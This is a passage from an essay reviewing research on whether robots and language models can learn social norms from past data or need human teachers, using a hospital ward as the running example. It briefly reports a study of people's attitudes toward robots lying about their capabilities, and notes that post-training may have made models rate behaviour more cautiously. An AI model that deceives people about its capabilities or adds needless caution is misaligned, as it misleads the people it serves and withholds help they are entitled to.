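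The comparison favours the models, though, because they estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of all people rate phone calls on a bus at 2 and the other half at 8. The average is 5, so every person is off by 3 points, and a model that answers 5 is exactly right even though nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is, more than their own preference. They also suggest that future studies give people and models the same task.

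Average ratings also leave out information that a robot needs. An average of 5 for phone calls could mean that people are sharply divided or that nobody cares much. Drinking water in a park and paying in a shop might both score close to 9, but people demand only the payment. The scale therefore separates what a community forbids from what it accepts, but not what it merely permits (a deontic force of 0) from what it requires (+1). It also doesn't measure prevalence.

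The ratings test knowledge of prohibitions much better than knowledge of prescriptions. They still matter a great deal, because prohibitions are the hardest norms for a robot to learn by watching. A language model could at least draft the starting norm base for the community to correct.

The models' errors suggest what would need correcting. Americans rated kissing at the movies 4.57 on average, but all four models rated it above 6. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films often show such kisses but rarely show them annoying the people nearby. Mumbling is the most considerate way to talk at the movies, and people rated it 4.00 on average, but all four models rated it below 2. Three of the models also rated reading in church much too low. People rated it above 6, probably because they thought of hymns and prayers rather than a private book, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73.

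Some errors were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points below the human average, whereas the three later models were all within 1.2 points of it. But the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A robot that checked its judgment against a second model would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent, whereas any churchgoer could correct the mistake about reading in one sentence.

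Strimling and colleagues noted that their results covered only the United States. Three of them, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), then tested newer models on 90 societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, they compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people. Within a society, the models' estimates tracked the ratings well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. No model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

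This contrast suggests that much of the models' success comes from norms that most societies share, such as not laughing at a funeral. Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates tracked the differences between societies fairly well for kissing (a correlation of 0.62) and flirting (0.58), but hardly at all for using a mobile phone (0.12) or talking (0.07). This is a problem for a hospital robot, which needs to know much more about talking than about kissing. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people write more openly about differences that involve vulgarity.

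The samples in the survey behind these comparisons were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the participants were students. However, GPT-5 was hardly any more accurate when the researchers asked it about students and compared its answers with students' ratings alone. The study compared whole societies, so it does not show how well a model would do with the rules of a single hospital.

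### From ratings to actions

A robot on a ward has to do more than judge how appropriate a behaviour is. It has to recognise that a doctor is examining the patient rather than chatting, identify the norm that applies, choose a specific action, and notice whether another norm conflicts with it. Strimling and colleagues described each situation in words, so their models never had to recognise one. If a robot gets each of these four steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right only about 81% of the time (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81).

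Abrams and colleagues built a test, SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), to see whether models use norms that nobody has mentioned. The model has to work out which object a speaker means. In one scene, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug", and Taylor is standing next to one clean mug and two dirty ones. Jordan presumably wants the clean mug, because people cook with clean things. Someone who was washing up would more likely mean a dirty one.

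The researchers wrote 120 such scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object implied by the norm won or tied for the most votes. They then used templates to turn these scenes into 9,000 questions covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

Given only a description of the scene, the 12 models averaged 44%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 57%. Adding a version of each scene in formal logic made little difference on average. Also listing the norms raised the average to 71%, and GPT-4.1 then answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

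This jump seems to support teaching, since GPT-4.1 could follow a norm when someone stated it but often failed to otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol improved similarly in *NormGym*.

But SNIC was difficult for people too. They could select several objects, and they chose only the expected one in 31% to 65% of answers, depending on the norm, and in half of all answers across the 51 scenes. They included it among their choices in 71% to 92% of answers. The list of norms may therefore have helped the models mainly by showing how the researchers wanted an ambiguous request to be read. GPT-4.1 very likely already had information about cooks preferring clean mugs. On a ward, a colleague could settle the same ambiguity by saying "the clean one, please", but that would clarify a request rather than teach a norm.

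The SNIC results also hint that models handle conflicts between norms poorly. Models that did well at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to do badly when a hazard, such as a broken plate on the floor, should have taken priority over dirty dishes. Abrams and colleagues think the models prioritize some tasks even when the situation calls for a different order. This evidence is only suggestive because the test covered so few models, all older than GPT-5.

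Tests with video require a model to recognise the situation for itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about clips filmed from a first-person view. The models did worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which norms made sense and which should take priority.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *NoRA* that nobody gives a robot a list of options to choose from. They also found that people often disagreed with the answers marked correct in *EgoNormia*. For one clip of someone mowing a lawn, the "correct" answer was to rake up the clippings, although the person still had grass to mow.

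In NoRA, a model sees frames from about five seconds of video and has to come up with reasonable next actions on its own, along with visible facts and reasons that support them. The score for each clip is

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

where A measures how well the proposed actions match a reference written by human annotators, F does the same for the facts, and S measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to each action. A model can't make up for poor actions with a good description, because a low value for any of the three pulls down the whole score.

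GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models on the 190 human-annotated clips, at 0.385. The models were usually best at facts and often worst at actions. Qwen3-VL 30B, for example, scored 0.40 for facts but 0.28 for actions. In a badminton clip, a smaller Qwen model proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net when the person wearing the camera was holding it out to a player nearby. The model recognised the game but missed what was happening between the players. A robot at a bedside would need to pick up that kind of detail to decide whether to speak or wait.

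These scores are hard to interpret because the reference lists only some of the reasonable actions. A score of 0.385 therefore does not mean that GPT-5.2 behaved properly 39% of the time. Li and colleagues checked 216 proposals that matched the reference poorly, and some contained reasonable actions that were missing from the list or that the scoring had failed to match. Correcting for these raised the average action score for the affected answers from 0.32 to 0.36, so such errors explain some of the low scores but not most of them.

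People did not match the reference closely either. Three people who watched 30 of the clips scored 0.257 for the action they chose, while the 12 models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on all 190 clips when asked simply for an action. The comparison was not controlled, because the people saw video rather than frames and some may not have known the activities. Still, the scores are not evidence that models understand norms less well than people do. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 reached 0.553 when it worked from annotation instructions, although the researchers had used it to help check the reference.

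A model that talks well about norms can easily seem more competent than the evidence shows. In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a system trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence. But Delphi only had to answer questions, not recognise a situation or act in one, so the ratings cannot show how a robot with the same knowledge would behave on a ward.

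### What post-training may have added

Strimling and colleagues credit the models' success to learning from text alone. But the models were commercial products that had also gone through post-training, in which people supply examples and ratings to teach a model how to respond. That teaching may account for part of the success.

It is hard to say how much post-training contributes to these scores. It helps a model follow requests such as "write only the estimate", so without it, even a model that had learned a great deal about norms could score badly. Post-training could also change the model's judgments. In the study of 90 societies, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from -2.5 to +2.5. This may have happened because raters rewarded caution during post-training, or because the training text contained so much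 about bad behaviour.

A better test would give the same scenarios to a base model, with only pretraining, and to its post-trained version. It should measure how well each model orders the scenarios separately from how close its ratings are to people's, because a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. GPT-5 explained more of the variation in ratings than GPT-4.5 did (91% against 89%), but its average error was larger. If the base model ordered the scenarios as well as the post-trained one, the knowledge would have come from text, and post-training would only have helped the model express it. If the base model did much worse, much of the post-trained model's success would be due to the people who provided the examples and ratings used in post-training.

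Delphi's abilities come more obviously from deliberate training. According to Abrams and colleagues, its training data included collections like *Social Chemistry 101*, which pairs situations from online forums with moral rules of thumb. It is less clear whether similar training would help with physical situations. Abrams and colleagues did not test it on SNIC, but *EgoNormia* describes post-training on large collections of norms as a promising direction.

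### Whether written instruction counts as teaching

Pretraining also depends on a kind of teaching. Nursing handbooks and etiquette guides consist largely of instructions people wrote for one another, and a model that learned norms from them benefited from their work. One could therefore argue that human teachers are already the main source of what robots know about norms.

But this would make the proposal trivially true. Hardly anyone doubts that norms come from people, and a hospital that accepted the argument would not have to do anything differently. The proposal has practical consequences only if it means that someone has to teach the robot itself, so learning from a nurses' handbook counts as unsupervised norm learning.

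A teacher can also prevent mistakes that a handbook writer wouldn't think to mention. The writer expects human readers, who don't need to recharge and know from experience not to unplug a ventilator, so she has no reason to warn them against unplugging one to charge themselves. A nurse teaching a robot can see that it is about to do this and stop it.

The people who rate a model's answers during post-training intend to teach it and can see its mistakes, but they judge its answers for users in general rather than for one ward. If their ratings explained most of what models know about norms, that would show that human teachers are valuable, but not that the nurses on the ward have to be among them.

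## Why changing norms and unfamiliar contexts are hard to learn from past data

A robot arrives on a ward with knowledge gathered earlier and mostly elsewhere. That knowledge can be very good, since language models predict average American ratings of everyday behaviour better than almost any individual American does. People who doubt that past data is enough often treat several problems as one, though these problems cause different failures.

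Suppose nurses on one ward have always called patients by their first names, and the hospital now asks them to use surnames. The robot's old data on how to address patients is now wrong. If the ward then opens a room where families sit with dying relatives, the data the robot has from other rooms may still be accurate, but none of it comes from a room like that. Nurses may also have left the corridor lights off until seven for years because the patients at the far end sleep badly, but nobody has ever written this down. And staff may want a robot to wait outside during an examination that a student nurse would be welcome to attend, and even a recent and complete record of how nurses behave could not show that.

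### When a norm changes

Malle and colleagues contrast norms with the practical goals that engineers usually give a robot. Saving a kilowatt-hour of electricity means the same thing every year, but the value of following a norm may shift in unexpected ways. They call such values nonstationary. A learner that pools all its observations as if the norm had stayed the same will learn a mixture of the old norm and the new one.

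Say that nurses used first names for nine years before the switch, and that the robot sees the same amount of evidence each year. If it weighs all years equally, it needs nine years of surnames to reach a tie. If it instead halves the weight of its evidence each year, then after one year of surnames the new norm has a weight of 1 and the old norm has a weight of

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 0.998

so the new norm is just ahead.

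Forgetting this fast is a problem for norms that rarely apply. If the robot last saw an evacuation five years ago, that evidence now has (1/2)^5, or about 3%, of its original weight. Slower forgetting preserves more of that weight but delays the switch to surnames. The half-life in the table is the time evidence takes to lose half its weight.

| Half-life of evidence | Years of the new norm needed for a tie | Weight left after five years |
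|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 3% |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 31% |
| No forgetting | 9 | 100% |

The robot could also discount old evidence about evacuations only when it sees another evacuation, rather than as time passes. It would then remember the norm however many years went by without one. But if the hospital moved the assembly point during those years, the robot would still head for the old one in the next fire, and only then would it get evidence of the mistake.

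The calculation also treats a norm as changing all at once. Strong demand for a behaviour can outlast the behaviour itself, perhaps because people can give up a norm without telling anyone. Malle and colleagues note that people sometimes misjudge how many others follow a norm. If most nurses have stopped using first names but each thinks her colleagues still insist on them, all of them may go on correcting trainees. Demand can also come before the behaviour, as when hospital managers insist on a new hygiene routine that hardly anyone follows yet.

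A robot that infers demand from behaviour will misjudge norms while they are changing. Malle and colleagues suggest treating demand, as a first approximation, as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how serious the consequences are. Suppose a robot has learned on a stable ward that the strength of demand for a behaviour, or the norm's deontic force, is usually its prevalence minus 0.1 (the figures are invented). When prevalence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the robot lowers its estimate of the force from 0.8 to 0.2, even if the senior nurses still demand the behaviour as firmly as before. If the robot values efficiency at 0.3, which is now more than the norm's estimated force, it would break the norm to save a little time.

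Text can remove some of this difficulty by stating a change directly. A model that reads "We've used surnames since March" doesn't need to infer the change from years of behaviour. However, a model can't learn from pretraining about changes that happened after its training data ended, no matter how it weighs older text.

It is harder to say how well current models track changing norms. *Reading the Room* argues that pretrained knowledge goes out of date, but the comparisons with survey ratings can't confirm this, because a model could match today's ratings even if it had no information about which ones have changed. *NormGym* keeps each hidden norm fixed, so it doesn't test this directly, but one of its results is suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol kept treating a nonexistent rule as real while others broke it unpunished, until one of its own moves was sanctioned. A lapsed norm would look much the same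 to a robot, since people would break it and nobody would object. But this was a single run with an artificial norm, so it is weak evidence about hospitals.

There is better evidence on differences between cultures than on change over time. Eriksson and colleagues' comparison of 90 societies found that models underestimated the differences by more than half. A society can change over time much as two societies differ, so models may underestimate change too, though this is only an analogy. Researchers could test it by repeating a survey some years later and comparing the new ratings with predictions from models whose training data ended before the second round. If the models made larger errors on scenarios whose ratings had changed than on the others, they would be describing past norms.

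### When the context is new

A context combines several features, so there are far more contexts than a robot can observe. Even a small ward might have ten kinds of place, four times of day, eight kinds of event and six groupings of people, which can combine in 1,920 ways. A robot will meet a few of these every day and most of them rarely or never.

The task is much easier if norms attach to single features, because this example has only 28 features (10 + 4 + 8 + 6) and a robot could soon learn about each one. Malle and colleagues leave open whether people respond to single features, such as someone else's phone or someone giving a speech, without first deciding what kind of situation they are in. A robot that did so could act sensibly in a combination of features it had never seen. But it would make mistakes when a norm depends on the combination itself, like the norm of announcing oneself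 when delivering medication in a patient's room.

Two experiments by Malle and colleagues in 2020 give some idea of how far norms carry over from one setting to another. In the norm-generation study, 80 participants from the online labour market Mechanical Turk each looked at pictures of four scenes, out of a set of eight that included a cave and a boardroom. They had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other half of the study, what one is "not allowed to do here". They listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and ranked the ten norms that the most people had named for each scene, which gave them 80 leading prescriptions and 80 leading prohibitions.

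Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) appeared on the list for only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46%). A robot given the lists for seven scenes would therefore have, on average, one in eight of the leading prescriptions for the eighth scene and just over half of its leading prohibitions.

The norm-detection study asked 100 people to judge norms they were given instead of coming up with their own. For each of four scenes, participants saw 14 actions and pressed a key to say whether each was prescribed or, in the other condition, prohibited. Half the actions came from that scene's list of leading norms and half from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted more than 90% of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those from other scenes. The gap was smaller for prohibitions, where they accepted roughly 80% of the scene's own and 70% of those from other scenes.

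The second study changes the meaning of the 87.5%. If people accept half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes, many norms that looked unique to one scene in the first study also apply elsewhere, but people didn't think of them there. Someone who sees a picture of a library thinks of reading before she thinks of wearing clothes, although libraries, restaurants and boardrooms all require clothes. A robot in an unfamiliar room could therefore carry over more norms than the first study suggests, particularly prohibitions, which are the hardest for it to learn by watching. But it could not rely on borrowed prescriptions, because people reject half of them.

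The samples were also very small for this purpose. Each participant in the norm-generation study saw half the scenes and answered one of the two questions, so only about 20 people answered a given question about a given scene. On average, 77% of them named the most common prescription, but fewer than a fifth, or about three people, named the tenth most common. One more answer could have moved a norm on or off a list and changed whether it counted as unique. For example, a norm in tenth place for the restaurant and eleventh for the beach would have counted as unique to the restaurant. In 2019, Malle and colleagues reported from initial research that 95% of prescriptions applied to only one context.

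A cave and a boardroom also have less in common than two rooms on the same ward. Malle and colleagues themselves expect entering a patient's room to involve many of the same norms whether the patient is alone or with a doctor. The studies are good evidence that people associate different prescriptions with different settings, but they don't show how often a hospital's robot would be unable to work out what to do.

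### When nobody has recorded the norm

A local norm may be old, stable and obvious to everyone on the ward but still be missing from every collection of text or video. Ownership is a simple example, because nobody publishes a list of who owns which mug. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that handles this problem by storing the probability that each object belongs to each person and, separately, rules about what it may do with objects that people own. It can learn a rule from a single case or generalise from several examples.

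The robot also reasons backwards from apparent violations. If it knows not to take other people's things, and it seems to have broken a rule by picking up an unmarked stapler, it can infer that the stapler probably belongs to someone. Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, with tasks that required moving objects while following several norms.

Their design separates a general rule from the local facts it depends on. A language model has already learned that people shouldn't use a colleague's mug without asking, so people on the ward only have to tell it that the blue one is Ana's. Many house rules probably divide this way, so locals have less to explain. The rule about the corridor lights is harder to divide. A model might have learned that people should let patients sleep, but it could not derive the seven o'clock time from that.

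Some local norms are written down, which is why manuals are one source for a starting norm base. In one of Malle and colleagues' examples, the robot must ask the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication, and a hospital would probably put that rule in writing. Manuals are less likely to include the small routines that staff learn in their first week.

A robot can still learn some unwritten norms that are missing from past data by watching after it arrives. If the lights on a ward stay off until seven every morning, a month of watching is enough to learn the pattern, but not whether anyone would mind if the robot turned them on earlier.

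The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body*, an opinion piece from October 2025, argues that more data alone will not prepare robots for human society. It proposes that a hospital robot learn bedside etiquette gradually on the job, from active teaching and from reactions such as frowns or people stepping away. The piece reports no experiment and relies on a comparison between young chimpanzees, which take years to learn nut-cracking by watching, and children, whom adults teach on purpose. The comparison makes it plausible that teaching is faster than watching. But a robot with a language model differs from a young chimpanzee because it has already learned from the writing of millions of people.

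### When the norm is for robots

Even a complete and current record of a ward's norms would mostly describe how people behave, and people may want robots to behave differently. For example, *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites a finding that people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted another person more when that person approached slowly. A fast robot may be easier to notice. If the finding holds on a ward, patients would trust a robot less if it copied the nurses' slow, considerate pace.

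Other differences concern a robot's authority. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision from a machine under identical circumstances and with the same outcome. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate the patient's autonomy. A general rule that robots should decide less than human nurses would fit only the first result.

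In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults about seven relationships, such as teacher and student or close friends. Some participants read about two humans and others about a human and an AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care to the AI relationships. In nearly all of these relationships, they wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the AI was the teacher. But no relationship differed completely from its human version. The survey asked people to imagine a superintelligent AI ten years in the future, so its results may not apply to a machine that carries medication today.

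Some norms for robots have no close human equivalent. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024, republished by AIhub) describes a study in which people judged three scenarios of robots deceiving someone. Participants accepted a lie that spared someone pain, as they might from a nurse, but did not accept a robot lying about its own capabilities. A nurse's colleagues already know roughly what a human body can do, so past data about nurses contains little about lies of this second kind. Andres Rosero, one of the researchers, says in the article that written scenarios provide a baseline, and that experiments with real or simulated interactions would probably give more insight.

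The most detailed comparisons use life-or-death dilemmas. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked people in Japan and the United States about four coal miners in a runaway train. A repairman or a repair robot can save them by opening a chute, but this will kill a fifth miner. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned the decision and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. The final analysis included 712 Japanese and 422 American participants.

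The Americans applied nearly the same norm to the robot and the repairman, with 54.8% permitting the robot to open the chute and 56.8% permitting the repairman. The Japanese participants permitted the robot more often than the repairman, 50.6% to 39.7%. The American figures weaken an earlier impression, from a smaller American study, that people expect robots more than humans to sacrifice one person for several. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed that study's answers about permissibility, the difference was not statistically significant, and they mention later American replications that found no difference.

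The contrast between the two countries is less certain. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so age or occupation might explain part of the difference. However, an experiment with older Japanese participants and a slightly different dilemma found a similar gap of ten points. Among participants who read about a robot, Komatsu and colleagues also excluded the 25% of Americans and 19% of Japanese who rejected it as a target of moral judgment.

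Blame followed a different pattern from permission. When the agent opened the chute, participants blamed the robot and the repairman about equally. When it refused, they blamed the robot more than the repairman, with average ratings of 23.7 and 14.3. This pattern did not differ reliably between the countries, although it was not significant among the Americans alone. A robot that learned from how people blame one another would therefore underestimate the blame for its own inaction. Learning from the blame it received might instead lead it to infer a stronger duty to intervene than people endorse when asked directly.

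Engineers also cannot replace the missing data with a simple principle, such as that robots should save as many people as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing the two people who had caused it.

Sometimes there may be no norm to learn yet. *More than just a Tool* (2024) reports 12 people's views on whether delivery robots should help others along the way. Six were open to robots having a social role, while seven thought robots should specialise in their deliveries or at least put them first, so at least one person held both views. Four thought service robots should always obey humans. These answers show how unsettled the question is, although 12 people are too few to represent a city.

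The definition of a norm is also hard to apply here, because it requires enough members of a community to follow the instruction. If every delivery robot in a city stops to help people, that may only reflect one company's software, so common behavior among robots is poor evidence of what the community accepts. Human teachers don't fully solve this problem. A nurse can tell a robot what she wants it to do during an examination, but if her colleagues have never thought about it, she is expressing a preference. Her answer might start a discussion that leads to a norm. Malle and colleagues hope for a similar discussion when a robot points out inconsistencies in what different teachers have told it.

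### Keeping a robot's norms up to date

Retrieval is one of several techniques that reduce a robot's dependence on past data. The robot looks up the hospital's current rules before it acts, so if the hospital updates its policy on names, the robot can follow the new norm the same day. This works only for norms that someone has written down and kept current. The person who updates the policy is a human informant, though she may be writing for the staff and not intend to teach a robot. If she forgets to update it, the robot will follow the old norm because the official policy still contains it.

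Staff can also write local rules into the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it begins a task. Current models use such rules well, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score in *NormGym* more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. But staff who write these rules are teaching the robot, so this method doesn't show that robots can learn norms without human teachers.

The 2020 experiments suggest that she would leave a lot out. In one minute, participants in the norm-generation study came up with an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms, depending on the scene. Yet people in the norm-detection study recognised nearly all of a scene's leading prescriptions when they saw them, including some that only a minority had thought of. It may therefore be better to have a language model draft a list and staff correct it. Staff would still have to think of any norm missing from the draft, probably including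 the one about the corridor lights.

In continual learning, a robot keeps updating its norms after deployment, as Tan and colleagues' robot did with ownership. It can do this without a teacher by watching, but then it must choose how fast to forget, and it will have difficulty telling norms from habits. A colleague can save it a year of observation by telling it "we stopped doing that in March."

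The robot can also ask when it is unsure. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask about a goal that matches none of its known duties. This would help in the new family room, where the robot can tell that it has no norms to follow. Asking helps less when a norm changes. On the day the ward switches to surnames, the robot has nine years of consistent evidence for first names and no reason to doubt it, so it will not ask, and someone will have to correct it unprompted.

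## Whether ordinary people are able to teach norms to robots

On the first day of the surname rule, a nurse hears the robot greet a patient as "Maria". To correct it well, she has to know the new norm and be able to put it into words. She has to notice the mistake, which is easy to miss while she is changing a dressing. She has to choose a useful correction, because "don't call her that" could be an objection to the name, to the tone or to talking to this patient at all. She also has to judge what information the robot already has, because a robot without the new rule needs a different explanation from one that has the rule but not the patient's surname.

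The fourth premise of the argument for human teachers is that ordinary people are able to teach norms. It holds only if most people can teach well enough for the robot to learn the norms their community actually has. Different kinds of teaching require different abilities. To instruct a robot, a teacher must be able to state the norm, but someone who could never write the rule down can still give evaluative feedback by saying "that was rude". Evaluative feedback depends more on noticing violations, since a nurse can instruct a robot before it has done anything wrong.

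### Knowing a norm and putting it into words

The 2020 experiments by Malle and colleagues suggest that most people know the common norms of the places they go. Language models can estimate average ratings of behaviour more accurately than most individuals can, but a teacher who slightly misjudges how rude it is to talk loudly on a bus can still teach a robot to speak quietly there.

Stating a norm is harder than recognising it, and people in those experiments listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. But they were working from a picture and had limited time. A nurse who walks the ward with a robot gets a reminder whenever it does something odd, so she may recall norms she would not have listed.

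Even a concept that people use every day can be hard to define. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a robot to build walls from coloured blocks in a simulated tabletop world. The participants knew that one of the researchers was playing the robot over a video link. One participant tried to explain a vertical line as blocks "above and below one another" in a "Northwest orientation". When the robot failed to understand, the participant pointed to two lines on the table and called one horizontal and the other vertical.

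People who can't describe a norm can sometimes demonstrate it instead. A nurse who can't explain the right way to announce oneself, for example, can do it while the robot watches. But she can't demonstrate a prohibition, such as the rule against entering the medicine room. She has to state it, or wait until it is broken and object.

### Choosing between instruction and evaluation

The most direct evidence on how people teach norms comes from *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, in which Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choices varied with the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action, and how much progress they had seen it make.

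Chi and Malle, with Eric Rosen and Eric Hsiung, reported a similar pattern in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022). People used both methods and chose between them according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that the choice also depends on the trust people develop in the robot as they teach.

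It makes sense for teachers to switch between instructing a robot and evaluating what it proposes. Suppose a robot could do one of four things at a patient's door and has no idea which is right. If a nurse instructs it, it learns the right action immediately. If she evaluates its first proposal instead, it learns the right action only one time in four, and otherwise still has three candidates. Once the robot proposes the right action nine times out of ten, an evaluation is enough to confirm the right action nine times out of ten. It also shows the nurse what the robot would have done without her, which she would never learn if she only gave instructions.

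These experiments are good evidence that people keep track of a robot's progress and adjust to it, which is part of judging what the robot knows. They are weaker evidence that the teaching works. Participants could concentrate on the learner, a simulation that proposed its actions for approval, so they didn't have to catch a mistake in the middle of other work. People can also choose a sensible teaching method without saying anything useful with it. An experiment of this kind also has to use norms that its participants already know. Most people can judge whether a robot should knock, but only a ward's own staff can teach it when to turn on the corridor lights there.

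### Noticing when the robot is wrong

People on a ward would mostly supervise a robot and step in when something went wrong. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of teaching with a physical robot arm. Each of the 60 participants watched the arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could push the arm towards a different hole at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the arm followed paths set in advance, and everyone received the full payment.

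Half of the participants had a competent robot that would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly by itself, and the other half had an incompetent one that would have placed only 25% correctly. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and were more prone to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.0171). Wang and colleagues had instead expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and to interrupt the incompetent one needlessly.

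This matters because some learning methods assume that an action was right if the teacher did not step in. How often that assumption holds depends on the robot's record. Suppose people correct 70% of an incompetent robot's errors and never interrupt its correct moves, while they correct 90% of a competent robot's errors but also interrupt 10% of its correct moves. These correction rates are invented, but the error rates come from the experiment. The table gives the results for 100 moves.

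| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and nobody steps in | 25 | 67.5 |
| Wrong, and nobody steps in | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of silences that mean "right" | 53% | 96% |
| Share of corrections that were needed | 100% | 75% |

A robot that still makes many mistakes would learn almost nothing from silence, although it most needs to learn at that stage. Once it makes few mistakes, it should be more sceptical about corrections.

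Errors in the experiment were easy to see, since anyone can tell that a red shape is heading for a blue hole. Many norm violations are harder to see because they are omissions. If a robot fails to announce itself, for example, a nurse may notice only when the patient is startled. On the other hand, someone who has followed a norm for years may immediately feel that it has been broken, and people have no such feeling about coloured shapes.

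### Leaving out what seems obvious

Teachers also have to decide how much to tell the robot, and they often tell it too little. In *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007) gave four people at the University of Hertfordshire the seemingly easy task of teaching a small robot to lower its gripper arm when a light shone on it and keep the arm raised otherwise. The participants moved the arm through a computer interface while the robot recorded what it should do in each situation.

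All four people turned the light on and lowered the robot's arm, then turned the light off and raised the arm. When they tested the robot, it lowered its arm in the light as they had wanted, but then raised it again at once and kept moving it up and down for as long as the light was on. They had not taught it to keep a lowered arm down in the light or a raised arm up in the dark. In situations it had not been taught, the robot copied the action from the most similar situation it knew, so with the arm down and the light on, it raised the arm.

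Saunders and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have thought only about the changes they wanted to see, or may have assumed that the robot would stay put unless told otherwise, as a person would. Their second study also suggests that people leave out things a robot needs to be told. Twelve people showed a robot how to lay a table, and the researchers describe four of the demonstrations in detail. One person explained that the knife goes to the right of the plate. Another began with "Put the plate here" and then mostly just named the objects in turn, although everyone had been told to show each object first and then make its position clear. The robot's replies may have encouraged the vagueness. An experimenter operated its voice, and it kept saying things like "I understand" however little the person had explained.

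Both studies were very small and used primitive robots. The omissions are still informative because all four teachers in the first study left out the same steps, so combining their instruction would not have filled the gaps.

Teachers can also leave their purpose unstated. In the wall-building study, one participant took a block out of a finished wall and told the robot to feel free to try completing it, without saying that this was a test. The researcher playing the robot understood and rebuilt the wall, but a robot that took "feel free" literally might have done nothing. Ramaraj and colleagues conclude that robots will have to infer such purposes, and ask when they cannot. They did not measure how often a robot would get them wrong. Teaching styles also differed a great deal, and the lessons took between 46 and 223 turns, although everyone taught the same task and completed it.

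### Choosing examples that teach something

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz compared ordinary teachers with an ideal one. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon what counts as a "house" by arranging two paper shapes on a table. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square underneath. The sizes of the pieces and the colour of the square didn't matter. People could show Simon a house or something that was not a house, or test it by asking whether an arrangement was a house.

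Each arrangement has six features: the colour, shape and size of the top piece, and the same for the bottom piece. After one example of a house, any combination of these features might be what makes it one, which leaves

2^6 = 64

possible rules. An ideal teacher then shows a second house that differs in all three features that don't matter. This removes them from suspicion and leaves 2^3 = 8 rules. She then shows three near misses, each of which changes just one of the features that do matter, and each near miss halves the number of remaining rules, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. Five examples are therefore enough.

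Only six of the 24 people (25%) narrowed Simon's possible rules to one, and they used about 11 examples on average. Almost everyone sensibly began with a house, but only two people showed a second house that differed in every irrelevant feature at once. People had more trouble with examples of what was not a house, and only about a third of those were as informative as possible. Some changed several features together, so Simon could not identify which mattered. A participant in the wall-building study similarly scattered the blocks over the table and told the robot that this was not a blue wall.

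The 25% figure understates how well people taught. Simon answered questions by a majority vote among the rules it still considered possible, so it could classify every arrangement correctly before it had narrowed those rules to one. Fourteen of the 24 people (58%) taught it well enough to do this, as did 18 of 20 other people who taught a simulated Simon, which was faster to test.

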